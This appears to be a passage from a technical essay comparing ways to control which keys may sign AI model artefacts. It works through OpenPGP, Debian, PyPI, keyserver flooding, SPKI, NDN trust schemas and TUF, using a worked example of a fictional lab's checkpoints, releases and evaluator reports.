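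Programs may also disagree about longer chains. In *Scoped trust (signatures)*, an exchange on the same list, Leo Gaspard reads the older standard as limiting only the first introducer's own certifications. A second introducer, appointed by the first, could then vouch for names outside the pattern. The person who replied reads the clause differently. For Sequoia, Walfield requires the final name to match every pattern on the path, which is the safer reading. He notes that PGP and GnuPG compute trust differently and that neither documents its rules, so a company that relies on these limits should test them in the programs its users have. One participant in the 2021 exchange says the feature is very rarely used, so few people have had reason to test it.

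### The four test signatures in OpenPGP

Suppose Ines has valid keys for Northlake's training service, its release officers and its evaluator. She checks the four test signatures with GnuPG, and it accepts all of them, including the two it should reject. Changing the owner trust doesn't help. If she sets the evaluator's owner trust to "none", GnuPG stops counting the evaluator's certifications of other keys but still reports a good signature on the weights.

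Trust signatures don't help either, because their depth, amount and pattern limit the people an introducer may vouch for, and the calculation doesn't use the artefact's name. Donald Stufft, an administrator of PyPI, the main index of Python packages, made this objection in 2016. *GnuPG signatures on PyPI* (Finney, 2017) quotes him as saying that GnuPG can confirm that he signed a package but not that he was allowed to. A valid signature from him on a project that isn't his should be trusted no more than an invalid one.

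Two fields in the standard look useful here. *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024) describes flags that can state whether a key is for signing data, encrypting it or certifying other keys, but these can't distinguish the four test signatures, which are all signatures on data. The other field, a notation, holds a name and a value that anyone can define under a domain they own. Northlake could certify the training key with a notation such as `artefact@northlake.example` set to "checkpoint". But the official list of notation names is empty, and *OpenPGP Signatures* (Gallagher, 2026), a draft update to the standard, leaves their meaning to applications. Northlake would have to give its users software that understands the notation, just as it would for a custom field in an X.509 certificate.

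An easier solution is to keep a separate keyring, which is a file of public keys, for each job. Ines puts the officers' keys in one file, the training key in a second and the evaluator's in a third, and tells her software which file to use for the artefact she is checking. The software then judges all four signatures correctly. For a release, she also needs a short script to check that two different officers have signed. Vouching has helped her fill the files with genuine keys, but what each key may sign depends on the choice of file.

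### How Debian decides who may upload a package

Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, has used this division of labour for years. It relies on vouching to establish who people are, and on a central list for what they may upload. Its roughly one thousand Debian Developers include nearly everyone with full upload rights. A newer contributor can become a Debian Maintainer, with rights over particular packages only:

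1. The applicant meets existing Developers, who check her identity and sign her key.
2. A Developer recommends her, and after approval Debian's keyring team adds her key to the keyring for Maintainers.
3. A Developer sends the archive server a signed command that contains the fingerprint of her key (a hash that identifies it) and the names of the packages she may upload.
4. When she uploads a package, the server checks that her key is in the keyring, that the signature is valid and that the package is on her list.

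The last check is authorised(K, N), the term that OpenPGP leaves out. A model hub could make the same check for Northlake by letting the training key upload to atlas-checkpoints, the evaluator's key to atlas-reports and the officers' keys to atlas. Northlake would still need its own rule requiring two officers' signatures, because Debian accepts an upload with one.

Debian's narrow limits on uploads apply only to Maintainers. A Developer with upload rights can upload any package, so a thief who steals one of those keys can try to replace anything in the archive. Ordinary users' computers check the archive's signature on an index of package hashes, not the uploader's key, and rely on Debian's server to have checked the uploader. Debian is therefore a central authority for these users, though it uses a web of trust to decide whom to admit.

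Debian also checks software from outside the project. Finney describes uscan, a tool that fetches a new version of a program from its original author and verifies the author's signature against a key the Debian packager has stored with the package. This too ties a key to a name. The check fails if the author stops signing, which became a practical concern when PyPI reconsidered its support for PGP.

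### PGP signatures on PyPI

PyPI let authors upload PGP signatures with their packages for many years, but stopped in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) bases the decision on an audit of about 50,000 signatures uploaded in the previous three years, made with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public keyservers, where people look up OpenPGP keys. Nearly half of the others had expired or had no valid signature connecting them to a name. That left roughly 385 keys (36%) that users could meaningfully verify signatures with. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, those signatures would have covered only 0.3% of files.

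The last figure is the most damaging, because a user who insisted on a signature could have installed almost nothing. The 36% is weaker evidence than it looks. The audit counted keys, not packages, so a key that signed one abandoned project counted as much as one that signed hundreds of releases. It also tested whether a stranger could find the key on a public server, but a Debian packager who had obtained a missing key from the author years earlier could still use it.

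Some people opposed the removal. In the discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a member of the OpenStack project, which makes cloud software, wrote that the low use of signatures was partly due to repeated signals that PyPI would drop the feature, which had led OpenStack to publish its signatures on a separate site. Another participant argued that the share of signed packages is irrelevant to someone who has checked a few signers and installs only their work. Barker (2023) agreed that the old system had major issues but disputed that it was "worse than useless", and wanted PyPI to keep it until a replacement was ready.

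They are right about timing, since PyPI did not introduce attestations based on Sigstore until 2024. They are also right about the careful user, but such a user can fetch signatures from the project's own site, as OpenStack's packagers do, and loses only some convenience. Better key distribution would have raised the audit's figures without answering Stufft's older objection, because PyPI's signatures came with no rule about which key could sign which project. Python's own release managers have since dropped PGP too. LWN reports the 2024 proposal to do so, and releases from version 3.14 on have only Sigstore signatures.

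### The flooding of the keyservers

So many keys were hard to find in 2023 partly because the main network of keyservers had collapsed. Its servers ran a program called SKS, copied every entry to each other and never deleted anything. Hansen, who took part in the early discussions, explains that the designers feared governments would force an operator to replace someone's key. If one server altered an entry, the others would reveal the change and restore the original.

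The same design let anyone permanently attach a certification to anyone else's key. In late June 2019, somebody attached nearly 150,000 of them to Hansen's key and about 55,000 to Gillmor's. Gillmor (2019) reports in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that his key grew to 17 megabytes and that GnuPG could usually no longer import it from the keyservers. For people who already had the flooded key, checking one version of a program he had signed took 145 seconds of processor time instead of the usual time of under one second.

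The attack made genuine keys unusable, but it did not get a false key accepted, because GnuPG's rule gives no weight to certifications from unknown signers, however many there are. The attack also gave people a reason to stop contacting keyservers, where they would have learned that a key had been stolen and revoked. Hansen worried most about Linux updates, since an attacker could flood the key of a company that distributes Linux and stop its customers' computers from verifying new packages.

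GnuPG's developers reacted within two weeks. Koch (2019), in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, announced that the program would by default ignore other people's certifications on keys from a keyserver. This protected users by removing the data that the web of trust needs, as Koch acknowledged in a note reproduced in Bisson (2019), *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*. The day after the release, Schwartz (2019), in *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, complained that the change broke Arch Linux's package installer, and a day later Arch reversed it in its own copy of GnuPG.

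Arch had good reason to care, because its installer uses the classic rule. A few senior members hold main keys. Every user's computer gives these keys marginal trust and treats a packager's key as valid once three of them have signed it, so one stolen main key is not enough to create a false packager. But the installer accepts any valid packager's signature on any package, so it would not stop a Borealis officer from signing Atlas.

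Hansen blames a defect in OpenPGP, which sets no limit on the number of certifications on a key. Walfield, replying on Sequoia's blog as Neal (2019), blames the design of SKS and the way GnuPG handled large keys. Sequoia imported Hansen's flooded key in 5.1 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a normal key, and kept working at full speed with other keys. This supports his criticism of GnuPG. But the flood would still have kept growing on the servers, so somebody had to stop strangers from adding certifications to other people's keys.

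A newer server, keys.openpgp.org, did this at first by leaving out all certifications made by other people. According to *recommendation for key servers* (Winter, 2021), since June 2021 it has published those that the key's owner has approved. Farah could approve the three certifications from Bo, Chen and Dana and ignore 150,000 from strangers. The drawback is that users again depend on a central server, at least for finding keys, though the server doesn't determine whom they trust.

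### Where vouching still works

The web of trust has lasted longest among people who know each other. In a message that Ryabitsev answers in *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org* (2019), Teemu Likonen says it generally works only in tight communities, which can easily distribute keys themselves. Linux kernel developers are one such community. When someone suggested that flooding the developers' keys could halt their work, Ryabitsev doubted it in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (2019), because he didn't think any of them refreshed their keys from the public servers.

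Most people who download a model have never met anyone at the company that made it, or anyone who has, so they have no trusted key from which to start a path of vouching. They could get a key from the developer's website, but then they would be trusting the website, and a company certificate would serve the same purpose with less effort.

Evaluators of AI models are a better fit for the web of trust because there are few of them and many meet at the same conferences. A newcomer such as Farah could collect three certifications there in an afternoon. These would show that the key is hers, but whoever accredits evaluators would still have to decide whether she is competent to judge Atlas.

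NVIDIA and IBM don't use vouching when they sign models, and OMS doesn't support OpenPGP signing. The closest widely available option is on Hugging Face, where users can add an OpenPGP key to their account and sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository. The site then marks those commits "Verified", but comparisons of software registries have found that very few Hugging Face users sign.

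The badge means that the commit's signature matches a key on the account. Nobody has vouched for that key, so the impostor behind Open-OSS could have gotten the badge by adding their own key. A user who has OpenAI's or Northlake's key fingerprint from another source can learn more by checking on her own computer whether the signature came from that key.

A signature on a commit covers the state of the whole repository, including a small pointer file for each large weight file that contains its SHA-256 hash. A Northlake employee who corrects a spelling mistake in the README and signs the commit has therefore also signed the weights, even if she is not allowed to release them.

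## Trust schemas that match key names to artefact names

A trust schema is a set of rules that state which keys may sign which artefacts, based on patterns in their names. Certificate chains and vouching establish whose key a verifier has, but the verifier still needs its own software or a separate keyring for each job to decide authorised(K, N). With a schema, Northlake can state in a dozen lines that training keys sign checkpoints, that release officers sign releases, and that an officer for Borealis cannot sign Atlas. The idea comes partly from a 1990s certificate design that tied keys directly to permissions.

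### Certificates that carry permissions

In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) object to certificates that only tie a key to a name, because a program deciding whether to allow something almost never needs the spelling of the key holder's name. Names were enough when people mostly dealt with acquaintances, because they could recall what they knew about the person, but they have nothing to recall about a stranger on the internet.

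Their design, SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), therefore certifies that a key has a permission. It takes its treatment of names from SDSI, a system by Ron Rivest and Butler Lampson in which each key holder defines their own names, so George's "fred" and Ines's "fred" can be different people. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) had already described PolicyMaker, which also ties keys to actions. For example, it could let a key approve purchases of up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 with a second key's signature.

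Leaving the name out also removes a point of attack. Suppose one certificate ties Ada's name to her key, and another ties the right to release Atlas to Ada's name. An attacker who corrupts either issuer can release Atlas. If a single certificate ties the right directly to the key, the attacker has only one issuer to corrupt. Northlake can still record whose key it is, in case it needs to investigate a bad release, but a false entry in that record doesn't allow anyone to sign.

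To work out what a chain of certificates permits, the verifier reduces each one to five parts:

- Issuer: the key that grants the permission.
- Subject: the key that receives it. The subject can also be a name, the hash of a file, or a group of which a certain number must agree.
- Delegation: whether the subject may pass the permission on, yes or no.
- Authorisation: the permission itself, written as a list that runs from the general to the specific.
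- Validity: the dates between which the grant counts.

Two certificates combine by this rule:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The rule applies only if S₁ = I₂, D₁ is "yes" and both intersections succeed. The verifier repeats it along the chain until one grant remains, from the verifier's own starting entry to the last key. The permission in that grant is the intersection of all the permissions in the chain.

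Suppose Northlake's root grants its release desk `(sign northlake atlas)` until 2030, with the right to delegate. The desk grants Ada `(sign northlake atlas release)` for 2027. A longer list is a narrower permission, so the intersection of the two grants is the longer list, and Ada may sign Atlas releases during 2027. If the desk had granted her `(sign northlake)`, she would have received only `(sign northlake atlas)`, because the desk cannot delegate more than it holds. A grant of `(sign northlake borealis)` would have failed, since its third word differs from the one in the root's grant. Name constraints in X.509 narrow along a chain in much the same way, but they limit the names of certificate holders, while these lists can name the artefacts.

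X.509 and OpenPGP let an issuer set how many further steps a chain may take, whereas SPKI lets the issuer only allow or forbid further delegation. Its designers rejected a numeric limit because nobody could predict the right number. A key holder may always need one more step, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. Limiting the depth also does little to stop a permission from spreading, since each holder can pass it to any number of others.

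SPKI can express the two-officer rule, which X.509 path validation cannot. The root grants the release permission to a group of three officers, and any two of them can approve a release by passing that permission to the same subject, such as the hash of the manifest for Atlas 1.0. Passing the permission to a hash counts as delegation, so the root has to let the officers delegate. A drawback is that two officers could then also appoint a new signing key.

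Ellison and colleagues illustrate the advantage of delegation with a firewall that protects a military network. A list of permitted names would be huge, and the firewall would also have to store rules about which branch of the military could edit which part. With SPKI, the firewall stores one entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key, and everyone below the Secretary receives permission through certificates. But this scatters the policy across thousands of certificates, so nobody can read in one place who may do what. A trust schema puts the rules in one file and uses certificates only to assign names to keys.

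### Names, rules and anchors

Trust schemas come from Named Data Networking (NDN), a proposed internet design in which every data packet is signed. Each packet has a name that looks like a file path, and the producer's signature covers both the name and the content. The packet also includes the name of the key that signed it. NDN distributes each public key in its own named, signed packet, which serves as a certificate.

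A verifier can therefore decide whether a key was entitled to sign an artefact by comparing the key's name with the artefact's. Yu, Afanasyev and colleagues (2015), in *Schematizing and Automating Trust in Named Data Networking*, turned this comparison into a general method. Their example is a blog where administrators authorise authors and authors sign articles. A developer could write these checks into the blog's program, but a mistake such as accepting an author's key where an administrator's is required would let authors authorise other authors.

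Their schema for the blog has three rules and an anchor. In simplified notation, with P for whatever comes before "blog" in the name:

| Rule | Name of what someone signs | Key that may sign it |
|---|---|---|
| article | P/blog/article/category/year/number | An author key of P/blog |
| author | P/blog/author/person/KEY/number | An administrator key of P/blog |
| admin | P/blog/admin/person/KEY/number | Another administrator key of P/blog, or its root key |
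| root | P/blog/KEY/number | None: the verifier already has /a/blog/KEY/1 |

The verifier captures P from the article's name and requires the same text in the key's name, so an author at one site cannot sign for another. Each rule also points to the rule for the signing key, linking the rules into a chain that must end at the trust anchor, here the blog's root key.

Checking an article called /a/blog/article/food/2015/1 goes as follows:

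1. The name fits the article rule, and P is /a. The signing key must therefore have a name of the form /a/blog/author/person/KEY/number. The packet names /a/blog/author/Yingdi/KEY/22, which fits.
2. The verifier fetches Yingdi's key and applies the author rule. An administrator called Alex signed it, as the rule requires.
3. It fetches Alex's key and applies the admin rule. Another administrator, Lixia, signed that key, and the rule allows this.
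4. It fetches Lixia's key and finds that /a/blog/KEY/1 signed it. That is the anchor, so the walk ends.
5. Only now does the verifier check signatures, starting with the anchor's signature on Lixia's key and working back to the article.

The verifier rejects the article if no rule matches a name, or if the chain loops or exceeds a set length. It would also reject an article from /another/blog, because the last step would require a root key under /another, but the anchor's name begins with /a. The schema can also set a minimum key size and the permitted algorithms.

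### Choosing the key when signing

The same rules can select a signing key. The software takes the name of the unsigned article, works out what the key's name must look like, and searches the user's stored keys for a match.

In the blog example, an administrator named Alex wants to publish his first article but has no author key. The software finds that he holds an administrator key, which may certify authors. It creates the key /a/blog/author/Alex/KEY/40, certifies it with the administrator key, and signs the article with the new key. The more powerful administrator key never signs an article. If Alex had held neither key, the search would have stopped at the anchor, and the software could have listed the keys he lacked.

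If a script on a Northlake training server tried to sign a release by mistake, it would fail before producing a signature. But an intruder on that server could use other signing software, so verifiers would still need to apply the schema themselves.

### DNSSEC as a single rule

Yu and colleagues also show that a strict hierarchy is a special case of a trust schema. Their example is modelled on DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's domain name system. The signing key's name must be a prefix of the name it signs, ignoring the parts that number the keys. The key /a/blog/KEY/1 needs a signature from a key one level up, such as /a/KEY/42, and that key needs one from the root, /KEY/2. Because the same rule applies to each signing key in turn, one rule and one trust anchor cover a hierarchy of any depth.

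Northlake could use this rule if it arranged its names like folders, with the training key directly above the checkpoints. The Update Framework, a design for securing software updates, likewise assigns keys to patterns of file paths. But under a pure prefix rule, a key for everything named /northlake/atlas could sign checkpoints, releases and reports. Rules like the blog's avoid this by letting a key in one branch sign only artefacts in another.

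### A schema for Northlake

Kathleen Nichols of the company Pollere designed a language for trust schemas called VerSec. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A New API in Support of NDN Trust Schema*, simplified it into LightVerSec. (The first author is Tianyuan Yu; Yingdi Yu led the 2015 paper.) python-ndn's *Light VerSec*, the documentation of a free Python library, sets out the syntax. A complete schema for Northlake could read:

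```
// Building blocks and the trust anchor
#KEY:  "KEY"/_/_/_
#lab:  "northlake"
#root: #lab/#KEY

// Desks that certify signing keys
#trainDesk:   #lab/"desk"/"training"/#KEY   <= #root
#releaseDesk: #lab/"desk"/"release"/#KEY    <= #root
#evalDesk:    #lab/"desk"/"evaluation"/#KEY <= #root

// Signing keys, each for one model
#trainer:   #lab/"trainer"/model/server/#KEY   <= #trainDesk
#officer:   #lab/"officer"/model/person/#KEY   <= #releaseDesk
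#evaluator: #lab/"evaluator"/model/tester/#KEY <= #evalDesk

// Artefacts
#checkpoint: #lab/"checkpoint"/model/run/step    <= #trainer
#release:    #lab/"release"/model/version/person <= #officer
#report:     #lab/"report"/model/version/test    <= #evaluator
```

Text in quotation marks must match exactly. An unquoted word, such as `model`, is a variable that matches any one part of a name, and an underscore matches any one part without storing it. A pattern matches only names with the same number of parts. The arrow `<=` means that a key of the kind on the right must sign what is on the left.

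A variable must have the same value in an artefact's name and in the name of the key that signs it. If `model` is "atlas" in a release name, it must also be "atlas" in the name of the officer's key. The same applies to the officer's name, so only a key certified for Ada can sign /northlake/release/atlas/1.0/ada, her statement for Atlas 1.0. The second part of every name is a fixed word, so no name can fit two rules by accident.

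Suppose Northlake has hired Dana as its outside evaluator. The schema decides the four test signatures like this:

| Signing key | Name on the artefact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training service | /northlake/checkpoint/atlas/run7/41000 | Accept: the names fit at every link to the root, and then the signatures pass |
| Training service | /northlake/release/atlas/1.0/ada | Reject at the first link: the rule requires "officer" and the key's name has "trainer" |
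| Dana | /northlake/report/atlas/1.0/redteam | Accept: the names fit at every link to the root, and then the signatures pass |
| Dana | /northlake/release/atlas/1.0/dana | Reject at the first link: the rule requires "officer" and the key's name has "evaluator" |

The verifier makes both rejections before it fetches a certificate or checks a signature. A Borealis officer who signs Atlas also fails at the first link, because `model` in her key's name is "borealis".

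An intruder who controls the training desk could issue a certificate with the name of an Atlas officer. The certified key would pass the first link but fail at the next, where the schema requires the release desk's signature and the certificate carries the training desk's. X.509 needed certificate policies to stop the same attack. An attacker with no genuine key could write the name of Ada's key into the signature file. All the names would then match the schema all the way to the root, and the forgery would fail only when the verifier tested the signature with Ada's real public key.

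The training service could also sign bad weights correctly named as a checkpoint, and an attacker could then offer the file to users as a release. The schema would accept the signature because it is valid for a checkpoint. A user is safe if her software checks that the signed name matches the one she requested, so Northlake would have to put the full name inside the signed manifest.

LightVerSec can list alternative signers, separated by a vertical bar, but cannot require signatures from two of them. The `person` variable makes it easy to check for two signatures with a short script, which looks for two valid release statements that cover the same manifest and end in different officers' names.

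### Tying a report to particular weights

Dana's report is called /northlake/report/atlas/1.0/redteam, and the schema confirms that she was allowed to sign it. The name doesn't identify the files she tested. Northlake might have sent her an early candidate and trained it for another week before release. Two officers might later sign different weights under the same version number. In either case, her signature would remain valid and the report would still pass.

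The solution is to include the hash of the weights' manifest in what Dana signs. If it goes into the name, the last rule becomes:

```
#report: #lab/"report"/model/version/weights/test & { weights: $onDisk() } <= #evaluator
```

The part in braces calls a function that the verifier's own software supplies. The software would first check the model files on the user's disk against their manifest, and this function would then compare the manifest's hash with the hash in the report's name. If Dana tested different weights, the hashes differ and the rule doesn't match. LightVerSec can't make this comparison with variables alone, because they link an artefact to its signing key, not to another artefact.

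Dana could instead put the hash in the body of the report, as in-toto statements do. This binds the report to the weights just as firmly, but the verifier then has to read the body in a separate step, because a trust schema applies only to names.

### What a schema does well

The main argument for trust schemas is least privilege, the principle that each key should be able to do only what its job requires. The internet draft *Defined-Trust Transport (DeftT) Protocol for Limited Domains* (Nichols, Jacobson and King, 2022) gives the example of a light switch, which has to be able to turn lights on and off but shouldn't be able to replace their software. A rule applied to each message distinguishes between these two commands, but an encrypted connection between switch and light doesn't.

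Narrow names also catch honest mistakes. *Schematized Trust in NDN* (Jacobson, 2014) starts with the example of internet providers whose routers take part in several separate routing systems. A wrong setting or a loose cable can feed one system's messages into another. If each key's name includes the network, the router and the routing program, the receiving router detects that a message doesn't belong. Similarly, a typing error could not cause a server that Northlake had set up for Borealis to publish a checkpoint as Atlas.

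A verifier compares names first, so it can reject a wrongly signed artefact with little work. This could be useful for AI models, whose weights may run to hundreds of gigabytes. OMS keeps the signature in a separate small file, so a program could read the names there and refuse the model before downloading any weights. A match at this stage is provisional, because anyone can write any name. The verifier can also remember keys it has checked, so it needs to walk the full chain only once for each key.

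The rules are short enough for a person to review. Named Data Networking's *Data-centric Trust in NDN* gives the example of a university that lets all computer science faculty open the doors of one building. That rule takes one line once the names are defined, and new staff members need only a certificate with the right name. If Northlake appoints a fourth officer or starts a third model, it likewise issues certificates and leaves the schema unchanged, whereas the Sigstore policy table in the section on certificates would need new rows. The guide adds that a schema works without an internet connection, which would suit a training cluster cut off from outside networks.

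This convenience makes naming keys a sensitive job, because whoever controls the release desk's key can create an Atlas officer by issuing a certificate with the right name in it. The schema shows a reviewer which kinds of key may sign a release, but not how many people hold such a key.

### Limits that follow from the design

Yu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the names must contain everything the decision depends on. To restrict access to sensor readings by time period, for example, the application must put the time of each reading into its name. Northlake may want users to accept a release only after an evaluator has reported passing scores. That rule depends on the contents of a second artefact, the evaluator's report, so it can't be written as a match between a key's name and a release's name. A rule about the user's purpose, such as allowing a model for research but not for medical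 advice, can't be written that way either unless someone adds the purpose to a name.

Long names also cause problems. A pattern has to match the whole name, so if Northlake later adds a part to its release names, verifiers with the old schema will reject every new release until they get the updated one.

The designers also assume that one party, the domain controller, owns the anchor, issues names and alone decides what the schema contains. This makes sense for a factory or a home. But at Northlake, Dana's right to sign reports depends on a certificate from the company whose model she judges, and Northlake could refuse to renew it after a bad result.

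The 2015 schemas allow several trust anchors, so Ines at the hospital could write her own schema in which Northlake's root leads to the keys for weights and a root chosen by Dana leads to the keys for reports. Northlake would then have no say over the reports, but Ines would have to maintain the schema and obtain both roots from sources she trusts.

In Nichols's system, the anchor signs the compiled schema, and each device receives the schema as a certificate. This stops others from tampering with the rules, but someone who steals the anchor's private key can rewrite them. Replacing the anchor means setting up every device again, which Nichols and colleagues do not expect anyone to do over the network.

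### Measurements and use

Most of the published measurements are of compiled schema size. In *Trust schemas and ICN*, Nichols (2021) describes a VerSec schema for household lights and switches, which compiles to 601 bytes. A simpler example in the 2022 draft compiles to 301 bytes. The compiler prints every chain of keys that could sign each kind of message, so the person who wrote the rules can see what they permit. The draft states that the computation needed to sign and check a message stays constant however many rules or devices there are, but it gives no timings.

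Yu, Ma and colleagues built a programming interface called Envelope around LightVerSec and tested it with a demonstration blog. Envelope checks one link at a time, starting with names, then expiry dates, then the signature. Their evaluation is a table comparing seven libraries, of which only Envelope has all four features they looked for. They conclude that its overhead is acceptable but report no running times, so the table is evidence only of convenience. The overhead would probably be negligible for a Northlake verifier, because comparing a few short names takes far less work than hashing the weights.

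Most known use of trust schemas is inside the NDN research community. The 2015 paper lists five NDN programs that used its prototype, including a chat application and a routing protocol. Support for signing took longer than support for verification. According to Yu, Ma and colleagues, the main C++ library that first implemented schemas could check data against a schema but could not use it to choose a signing key. The NDN guide reports that all major NDN implementations now support at least one trust language.

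Outside that community, the energy sector has come closest to adopting the idea. In 2022 Operant Networks, which employed one of the draft's authors, was extending Nichols's system for solar installations and similar equipment. The draft reports that small-scale uses had performed well but gives no figures. Toerless, who reviewed it for the Internet Engineering Task Force in *Iotdir early review of draft-nichols-iotops-defined-trust-transport-01*, welcomed the work but found that much of the text read like a research paper. The 2024 revision by Nichols, Jacobson and King expired in February 2025 without becoming a standard.

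That revision is explicitly for closed networks under a single authority. Northlake's training cluster is one, since the company assigns every name and can install the schema on every machine. A public model hub is not, because its publishers have no common authority and its users choose their own software.

None of the model-signing tools described so far reads a trust schema, but Northlake could use one without adopting the rest of NDN. The checking function in python-ndn takes the artefact's name and the key's name and returns true or false. A script could call it for each link of the chain, while existing tools check the signatures and file hashes. Northlake would have to write that script, put matching names in its certificates and manifests, and persuade its users to run the script before they load a model.

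## Delegated roles that assign files to keys

A delegated role is a named set of keys that may sign for certain file paths. The owner of a repository (a collection of files that users download) publishes a signed list of these roles, and the user's software looks up a file's path in the list to find out whose signatures to require. The best-known design is The Update Framework, or TUF. TUF lists the actual keys, whereas a trust schema gives patterns of key names. TUF can also require several signatures, so Northlake's two-officer rule needs no extra script.

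### Planning for stolen keys

TUF's designers assume that someone will eventually steal a signing key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins from August 2008. In one, an intruder reached the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora's staff typed the signing key's passphrase on that machine, so the intruder might have recorded it. Fedora then sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key.

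Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat used the company's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed that the key never left its hardware, but anyone who can get arbitrary files signed can do as much harm as someone who has the key. Red Hat also had no secure way to make its customers' computers reject the malicious packages.

Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the probability that someone steals it multiplied by the damage a thief could do with it. They concede that nobody can measure either number well, but the definition still leads to a practical rule. A key on a public server is easy to steal, so it should have little power, while a powerful key should stay offline and should need other keys to sign with it. If a role needs t signatures, a thief with t − 1 of its keys can't forge anything. Every update system they examined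 that signed its files required only one key's signature.

### The four top-level roles

The Update Framework's specification divides authority among four roles. The table below assumes that a thief has enough keys to meet one role's threshold and can answer users' requests, for example by running a mirror (a server that copies the repository).

| Role | What it signs | What its keys alone give a thief |
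|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles | Everything, because the thief can name new keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file, and any delegations | Nothing without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | The power to hide new releases until other signed lists expire |

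A thief who has both the timestamp and snapshot keys can show users a mixture of old and new lists that never existed together. If the thief also has the targets keys, they can distribute malicious files.

The second row is less reassuring than it looks, because some repositories keep the snapshot key online along with the timestamp key. The timestamp key has to be online so that a program can re-sign the timestamp file regularly. An intruder on a server that holds both keys can use them, leaving only the targets keys to protect users. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* recommends separating the two roles mainly so that the snapshot keys can stay offline and the timestamp file can stay small. Software downloads the timestamp file very often, while the snapshot file grows with the number of delegated roles.

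When Ines at the hospital wants Atlas 1.1, her software does the following:

1. It starts from the root file it came with and fetches any newer ones, which is also how Northlake can replace its root keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date, and that the file is no older than the last one it saw.
3. It downloads the snapshot file, which must match the hash in the timestamp file.
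4. It downloads the targets file, which must have the version number given in the snapshot file.
5. It searches the targets file and its delegations for the path it wants, downloads that file, and compares its hash with the one listed.

This prevents someone from passing off Atlas 1.0 as 1.1, because the list ties the path for version 1.1 to one hash, which the old manifest doesn't have. If the officers withdraw 1.0 because of a dangerous fault, they sign a new list without it. An attacker who blocks Ines's connection can keep her on the old list only until the timestamp file expires, and then her software reports a problem. The drawback is that Northlake must keep renewing its signatures. If the timestamp service is still down when its last file expires, honest users can't update.

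### A delegation field by field

In TUF, people sign lists of files and not the files themselves. Northlake could list the manifest of each Atlas version and leave the individual weight files to the manifest. The delegations in its targets file might read as follows, with the public keys omitted and short names in place of the real key identifiers, which are hashes:

```
"delegations": {
  "keys": { "ADA": ..., "BEN": ..., "CLEO": ...,
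            "TRAIN": ..., "DANA": ... },
  "roles": [
    { "name": "atlas-release",
      "keyids": ["ADA", "BEN", "CLEO"], "threshold": 2,
      "paths": ["atlas/release/*/*"], "terminating": true },
    { "name": "atlas-checkpoints",
      "keyids": ["TRAIN"], "threshold": 1,
      "paths": ["atlas/checkpoint/*/*"], "terminating": true },
    { "name": "atlas-reports",
      "keyids": ["DANA"], "threshold": 1,
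      "paths": ["atlas/report/*/*"], "terminating": true }
  ]
}
```

- `keys` holds the public keys. They need no certificates, because the signature on the targets file vouches for them.
- `name` is the name of the role and of the list it signs, so the officers sign a file called atlas-release.json.
- `keyids` and `threshold` state which keys count and how many must sign. TUF counts keys, not people, so Ada could meet the threshold alone if Northlake listed two keys for her.
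- `paths` holds the patterns. An asterisk stands for any text within one part of a path but shouldn't match a slash. The pattern `atlas/*` therefore covers atlas/readme.txt but not atlas/release/1.0/manifest.json. A repository with a huge number of files can instead divide them into groups by the first characters of each path's hash.
- `terminating` states whether the search stops at this role if the role has no entry for the file.

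A delegated role can delegate in turn. The training team, for example, could give each run its own key. The file's path must match a pattern at every step of the chain, so no role can delegate paths that it wasn't assigned.

Northlake also has to protect the top-level targets keys as carefully as the officers' keys. A role keeps its own authority after delegating it, so the holders of the targets keys could list a false Atlas 1.0. Ines's software would find that entry first and never check for the officers' signatures. So Northlake should keep the targets keys offline and require signatures from at least two of them.

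### How the software searches overlapping delegations

Two delegations can cover the same path. The software first looks for an entry in the current role. If it finds none, it searches that role's matching delegations in the order they are listed, finishing each one and everything below it before moving to the next.

Suppose Northlake adds a fourth role, "website", at the end of the list so that its web team can publish pictures and sample files. Someone carelessly gives it the pattern `atlas/*/*/*`, which also covers releases. Ines then requests Atlas 1.1 before the officers have signed it. Her software finds no entry for 1.1 in atlas-release and stops because that delegation is terminating. If the delegation were not terminating, the software would go on to the website role, and a thief with the web team's key could supply a false Atlas 1.1.

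The order matters even with the flag. If "website" came first, its entry for a release would override the officers' entry.

An attacker might also try to skip atlas-release by withholding its list or supplying one with a single officer's signature. The specification prevents this by requiring the software to stop searching and report that it can't find the file.

### The four test signatures in TUF

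For this test, each signer puts the file into the list that its own role signs:

| Signing key | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training service | atlas/checkpoint/run7/41000.json | Accept: the path belongs to atlas-checkpoints |
| Training service | atlas/release/1.0/manifest.json | Reject: the path doesn't match the training role's pattern |
| Dana | atlas/report/1.0/redteam.json | Accept: the path belongs to atlas-reports |
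| Dana | atlas/release/1.0/manifest.json | Reject: the path doesn't match the evaluator role's pattern |

TUF therefore gets all four right. It also rejects a release list that only Ada has signed, and one signed by two Borealis officers, whose keys aren't in the Atlas role. As with a trust schema, a web page could still lead Ines to request the wrong path.

### TUF compared with a trust schema

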